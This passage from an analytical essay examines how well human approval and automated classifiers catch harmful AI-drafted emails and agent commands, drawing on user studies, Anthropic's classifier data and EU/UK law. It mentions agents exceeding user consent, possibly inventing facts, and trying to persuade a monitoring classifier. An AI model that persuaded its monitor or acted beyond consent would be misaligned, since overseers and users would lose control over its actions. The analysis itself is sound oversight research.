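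The model could still help with approval fatigue if it replaced a system that asks at every step. Zhou and colleagues compared it only with a check at the end, so their experiment can't show whether fewer prompts would make people read each one more carefully. A system could also add a check right after a visible failure, when people seem to be more alert, though perhaps only briefly.

### Showing the approver where to look

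Once the agent asks, the approver still has to find any error. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried to make this easier in three studies with 12 people each. In the first, which produced the many wrong answers about aquarium passes, participants used an existing agent that listed its steps at length. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer.

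The second study compared three summaries of an agent's work: a flowchart of its steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements along with the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. The checklist also took the longest, averaging about nine minutes per task. Each summary was used with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap.

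For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the agent's full record and linked each requirement to the relevant evidence. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the old one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when they found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
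| Average confidence when they missed an error (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The small rise in accuracy came from accepting more right answers, not from catching more errors. Participants made 48 judgments with each interface, and the percentages correspond to 35 correct judgments with the old one and 37 with the new one. With the new interface, they accepted all 24 right answers, so the other 13 correct judgments were wrong answers they caught. Judging from the published averages, they rejected two right answers with the old interface, which also leaves 13 caught. They therefore caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers, or 54%, with both interfaces.

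Participants found those errors about 15% faster with the new interface, which would be useful if it held up in a larger study. But they were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. The interface put a green tick next to each requirement the agent counted as met, even if the agent was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence.

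Other displays help writers keep control of their text, but the studies of them didn't test whether writers catch errors. *AnchoredAI* (2025) attached an AI's comments to specific passages instead of putting them in a chat window. Writers pasted fewer words, made more selective edits and felt more ownership, while the quality of their revisions stayed about the same. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, built an interface that shows writers how closely their text matches the AI's suggestion. It seemed to make people more aware of what they had reused, but only four people tried it.

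### Which remedies raise the catch rate

| Remedy | Errors caught | Time | What people felt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging first (Everett and colleagues) | Not measured | 57 seconds more per case, possibly chance | 97% said the AI's advice raised their confidence, against 96% who saw it first |
| Forcing steps (Buçinca and colleagues) | Right ingredient despite wrong advice: 8% to 27% | Up to 30 seconds of enforced waiting | The system seemed more complex |
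| Written reasons (Tao and colleagues) | 35% to 59% | About 22 seconds more per suggestion | Not measured |
| Question about assumptions (Ghosh and colleagues) | Largest fall in overreliance | No added mental load | The what-if question seemed more helpful |
| "Early Draft" label (Atlassian) | No separate figure | No separate figure | More willing to criticise |
| Scheduled checks (Zhou and colleagues) | Not measured | 13.5% less | 81% thought they reduced errors |
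| Linked checklist (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | 54% with and without | 15% less when finding an error | More confident, especially when wrong |

The clearest gains came from remedies that made people think for themselves before they could accept the AI's work, for example by writing a reason or naming an assumption. The 30-second wait fits this pattern less clearly because it didn't require people to produce anything, although they may have used the time to form an answer. Better displays and better timing made the work quicker and more pleasant, but there is no good evidence yet that they raise the catch rate. The linked checklist is the clearest example of a remedy that strengthened people's feeling of having checked without helping them catch more errors.

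Requiring reviewers to write down their reasons is the most promising option for AI-written drafts, but the evidence comes from one class activity in which students judged suggestions about their own work. Most of the other experiments also lasted an hour or less. An employee who has to justify every email for months may learn to type "looks fine" each time, which would take little more thought than clicking to approve.

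## What approval is worth as a safety layer

The value of an approval step depends on how many harmful drafts reach the approver as well as on how many the approver stops. If a share b of all drafts is harmful and approvers catch a share d of the harmful ones, then:

share of drafts that are harmful and still go out = b × (1 − d)

Suppose 2% of 10,000 drafts are harmful. Approvers who catch 60% of those 200 drafts let 80 through, and approvers who catch 14% let 172 through. In the second case, the company would do slightly better to drop the approval step and switch to an AI model that writes a sixth fewer harmful drafts. But this calculation counts every harmful draft equally, so it undervalues an approver who reliably stops the worst ones.

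### A person behind an automated check

If a draft has to pass two layers, such as an automated check and a person, it is tempting to multiply their miss rates:

share that gets through both = b × (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂)

Two layers that each catch 90% of harmful drafts would together let just 1% through if their misses were independent, meaning that a draft the first layer misses is no harder than any other for the second to catch. Otherwise, the calculation has to use the second layer's catch rate among the drafts the first one missed, which are often the difficult ones.

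This is rarely possible to check, but the experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command allows it. Anthropic ran its classifier on the same commands and reported how its decisions overlapped with the testers' decisions.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

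Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The classifier alone stopped 89.0%, and independent misses would have given about 90.5%.

The dependence is easier to see among the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Testers refused 5.2% of these, compared with 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked. If the misses were independent, we would expect testers to have refused about 16 of the 116, but they refused 6. A shortfall that large would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if each command was a separate trial. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, and if a few repeated ones account for most of the 116, a shortfall that large would happen by chance more often.

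Testers refused 143 commands, more than the 116 the classifier missed. If their refusals had included all 116, the two layers together would have stopped everything, even with a human catch rate of 13.6%. A weak second layer can therefore be very valuable, but only if it catches what the first layer misses.

The overlap also affects how much reading time each extra catch takes. Suppose one action in a thousand is dangerous and a person spends eight seconds on each prompt, as people did in the simulated day of errands. At the testers' catch rate, people working without a classifier would stop one dangerous command for every 7,400 prompts, or about 16 hours of reading. With the classifier already in place, they would stop one additional dangerous command for about every 175,000 prompts, or 390 hours. That much reading might be worthwhile if a hospital's records were at risk, but hardly for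 a scratch file.

These figures come from one study of commands, conducted by the company that sells the classifier. Nobody tested the two layers in sequence. People who knew that a check had already approved the action might relax, or they might read more carefully because they saw fewer prompts.

The overlap in the errors that an automated check and an employee miss could well be smaller for emails, because the two draw on different information. The check might flag a draft that quotes the wrong price from a public list, while the employee notices that it gives away their only free afternoon. But this advantage disappears if the employee's information comes from the draft.

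### When the draft supplies the facts

Suppose a supplier sends three long emails about a late delivery. The AI drafts a reply that accepts that a port strike caused the delay and waives the late fee. But the supplier had mentioned the strike only as a risk to later shipments. A manager who reads the draft without rereading the emails will probably find it fair, because waiving the fee would be reasonable if the strike had caused the delay.

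Anchoring and automation bias can both make this worse, but the problem doesn't depend on either. A careful and sceptical manager would make the same mistake if the draft were their only account of what happened. A radiologist given a suggested category for a mammogram, by contrast, still has the image.

This limits what additional approvers can do. Let s be the share of harmful drafts whose fault lies in something that approvers know only from the draft, and c the share of the other harmful drafts that each approver catches. If the approvers are otherwise independent:

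catch rate with n approvers = (1 − s) × (1 − (1 − c)ⁿ)

Suppose 60% of harmful drafts can be caught by reading the draft alone (c), and each approver independently misses 40% of those (s). One approver then catches 36% of all harmful drafts, and two catch about 50%. Multiplying the two approvers' overall miss rates would give a catch rate of 59%, which is too high because both miss the drafts whose harm can't be seen in the text. Adding approvers who read only the draft can't raise the catch rate above 60%, but an approver who also opens the supplier's emails can catch more.

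Engineers call it a common-mode failure when a single cause defeats several safeguards at once. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term in describing the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The operators were a safeguard against equipment failure, but they relied on the equipment to know the state of the reactor.

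Anthropic designed its classifier to avoid a similar dependence. When the classifier judges a coding agent's action, it sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands. The system first removes everything else the agent has written, along with tool results such as the contents of files. The company was concerned that the agent might otherwise persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed.

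Anthropic also tried giving the classifier the agent's messages and tool results, but it then did worse on tests of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. When it was given neither these nor the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The classifier therefore worked best when it was given the request and the proposed action, but not the agent's explanation of how they fit together.

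Someone approving an email can get a similar view by reading the incoming message before the draft. This is harder when the draft also uses a hotel booking and two older conversations, because the approver has to find and open each of them. Withholding information also has a drawback. Anthropic's classifier never sees the agent's search results, so it can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. An approver should be able to see where a fact came from, but a link to the original message is safer for this than the AI's summary.

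### Which approvals to keep

One proposal is to ask for approval only when an action is rare, high-stakes or irreversible. People would see fewer prompts, and a larger share of them would matter. Suppose again that one action in a thousand is dangerous, and that a rule picks out 1% of actions, including half of the dangerous ones. One prompt in 20 would then concern a dangerous action.

For this rule to beat a catch rate of 13.6% across all dangerous actions, people would need to catch more than 27% of the half they saw. That seems achievable, since people in the simulated day refused about 60% of overreaching requests in plain language. But the rule would never send the other half of the dangerous actions to a person, and those misses count as much as the approver's.

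Such a rule is also harder to write for emails than for commands. Nobody can reliably take back a sent email, so "irreversible" would cover nearly all of them. The stakes are hard to judge from the form of a message, too. "Yes, Friday works" may commit a company to more than a five-page report does, and the person who knows this is often the one the rule was meant to avoid interrupting.

Another proposal is to replace routine approvals with automated checks, and some companies are already doing so. Anthropic made automated checks the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, 2026. On October 22, it announced that most Claude apps on those plans would follow the next week. When the classifier that runs these checks blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system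 returns to manual approval.

The case for this change is strong if the alternative is an approver who clicks through everything, but much weaker if the approver is careful. When Anthropic first described the classifier, it called the change "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. In Anthropic's tests at the time, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work, but let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone too far. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier.

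Those 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so a person may have stopped some of the roughly nine that the classifier missed. That would fit Anthropic's finding that, in most of the misses, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

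Users know what they meant to do, which is information the classifier lacks. Briefly asking them whether they meant to overwrite the shared history might get a much better answer than showing them the command. Currently, though, the system involves users mainly when the classifier blocks something, so they can correct its false alarms but aren't asked about the dangerous actions it allows.

Automated checks would replace approval even less completely for emails. A program can compare a deadline with a calendar, but if a draft offers to mentor a colleague, the program can't determine whether the employee is willing unless the employee has told it. The recipient will treat the offer as the employee's own.

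The best reason to keep some approvals, even if they catch very few errors, is that the approver's permission is part of what entitles an agent to act. When an agent buys something, it spends the shopper's money, and a signed email can commit its sender to hours of work. Approval also identifies someone who has to answer for the result.

But permission means little if the approver doesn't know what they are permitting. Someone who approves "python3 setup.py" has hardly agreed to whatever the script deletes. Consent also needs a clear description of the action, though the approver has less to check than when looking for errors. A shopper can consent to a $60 purchase after seeing the item, price and seller, without checking whether the same thing costs $45 elsewhere.

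### Who takes the blame

Elish argues that responsibility often falls on people who had little control over what went wrong. She calls this a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed and managed it.

Less than two weeks after the accident at Three Mile Island, the Los Angeles Times blamed it mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators had made serious mistakes, but designers had given them a control room without a direct water-level indicator, and managers had ignored persistent trouble with the filters that started the accident. Her evidence comes from a few famous accidents and the press coverage of them, so it can't establish how often people are blamed unfairly, but it does show that having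 a person at the controls can draw attention away from everyone else involved.

It is fair to hold approvers responsible for a message to the extent that they had the time, information and authority to refuse it. The employee who refuses the client proposal can write their own email in a few minutes, so it seems fair to hold them to what they send. A nurse who has to get through 200 drafted replies in a shift can't check each one against the patient's record. If the hospital answers a complaint by pointing out that the nurse approved the message, the approval has protected the hospital more than the patient.

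Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. For example, people may give more weight to whatever the algorithm highlights without noticing. Requiring oversight can still make a flawed system seem acceptable, because officials can say that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, blame shifts from the agency and the vendor to front-line staff.

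Green wants institutions to take on the burden instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works, and the public would review both. This process could be slow, and if the system would be used anyway, an imperfect reviewer is better than none in the meantime. But that argument fails if people accepted the system because it had a reviewer.

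To apply the formula from the start of this section, suppose an agency would use an algorithm on 1,000 cases a year without human review, and 2% of its decisions, or 20, would be harmful. If adding reviewers who catch 30% of harmful decisions persuades the agency to use the algorithm on 2,000 cases, 28 harmful decisions get through. Whether the public is worse off depends on how many harmful decisions officials would have made on their own in the other 1,000 cases, which the agency ought to find out first.

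Human review remains the usual safeguard. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) writes that it appears throughout current American rules and proposals for AI in government, including the White House's National Policy Framework. Like Green, Spatola doubts that having a person review the output is enough to preserve accountability.

### What the law asks of an approver

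Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively and can disregard or reverse their output. The article also names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text.

These requirements don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as many recruitment tools, and to August 2, 2028 for high-risk systems in certain regulated products. An assistant that drafts ordinary office emails would usually fall outside Article 14.

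The duty to enable awareness is weak. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier see difficulties in enforcing it and argue that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. The failed warnings in the opinion experiments support their concern. An employer can undo any effect of the provider's training by giving an approver ten seconds per draft.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a photograph. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for police and border control. The two people can catch each other's mistakes if each compares the original images instead of relying on the same AI-written summary of the match, whose errors they would share.

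Data protection law applies a different test, which is whether a person was really involved in a decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British version set special rules for decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect someone. Having a person click to approve the decision isn't enough to avoid those rules. In Britain, a decision counts as solely automated unless there is "meaningful human involvement".

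In March 2026, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) for consultation. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should consider the relevant data, understand the system's limits, and have the authority to change the outcome before it takes effect. This applies to every decision, so occasional spot checks aren't enough. The guidance will inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

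The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that many employers fell short of this standard in recruitment. Most employers believed their tools only supported decisions, because a manager chose which candidates went forward, but they couldn't consistently show that managers looked beyond the scores. In one case study, a manager reads the applications that the tool has marked green, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The manager is meaningfully involved in some of these decisions, but the ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button.

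Employers also have an incentive to claim that a person was meaningfully involved. If a decision isn't solely automated, they don't have to provide the safeguards for automated decisions, which include information about the decision and a way to contest it. An approval that added nothing could therefore deprive a rejected candidate of those protections, which is close to what Green warned about.

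In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million over the automated suspension and deactivation of drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair, who said a human should have reviewed these decisions first. The fine also covered a failure to inform drivers properly, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber said it would appeal. The complaint was that adequate review was missing, so the case gives little guidance on how a company could prove that its review is genuine.

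### How to show that an approval is meaningful

According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO thought decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with the system and couldn't show they had genuinely assessed its output. The second condition is essential because a careful reviewer and a random one can both approve 97% of drafts.

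The ICO's *Human review* lists evidence that an organisation should keep, including a log of the decisions that reviewers overrode, with their reasons, and a plan for testing samples. Reviewers should also have suitable qualifications and a manageable caseload. An override log is useful evidence that reviewers have real authority and sometimes use it, but it can't show how many bad decisions they approved.

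To estimate that, an employer could mix known errors with sound cases in the ordinary queue, then remove the errors before they take effect. The errors should matter in the job and be easy enough to miss that an approver plausibly could. In the ICO's case study, that would mean giving some strong candidates a red score and checking whether the manager overrides it.

A small test can't prove much. If an approver catches all 30 planted errors, the employer can be 95% confident only that the approver misses fewer than about one in ten such errors. Approvers who know about the test may also become more careful, although the employer would presumably welcome that if it lasted.

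Planted errors work less well when there is no clear right answer. In hiring, an employer could instead take applications from past rounds and show each one to two managers, with a green score for one and a red score for the other. If managers advanced 60% of the applications when they were marked green and 20% when they were marked red, the score would have changed the rate by 40 percentage points. The change would be zero if managers ignored the score and 100 points if they always followed it. Some influence may be reasonable if the scores are usually informative, but an employer that found a change of 90 points could hardly claim that its managers were making the decisions.

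Even a good result would show only what managers can do, but the ICO's standard applies to each decision. A manager who catches every planted error one day may skim the red pile later that week. An employer would therefore also need a record from each case, ideally one the manager couldn't have copied from the AI's output. For example, the tool could hide the score until the manager has written down the fact in the application that counts most for or against the candidate. This might take half a minute per application, which would use up some of the time the employer bought the tool to save.
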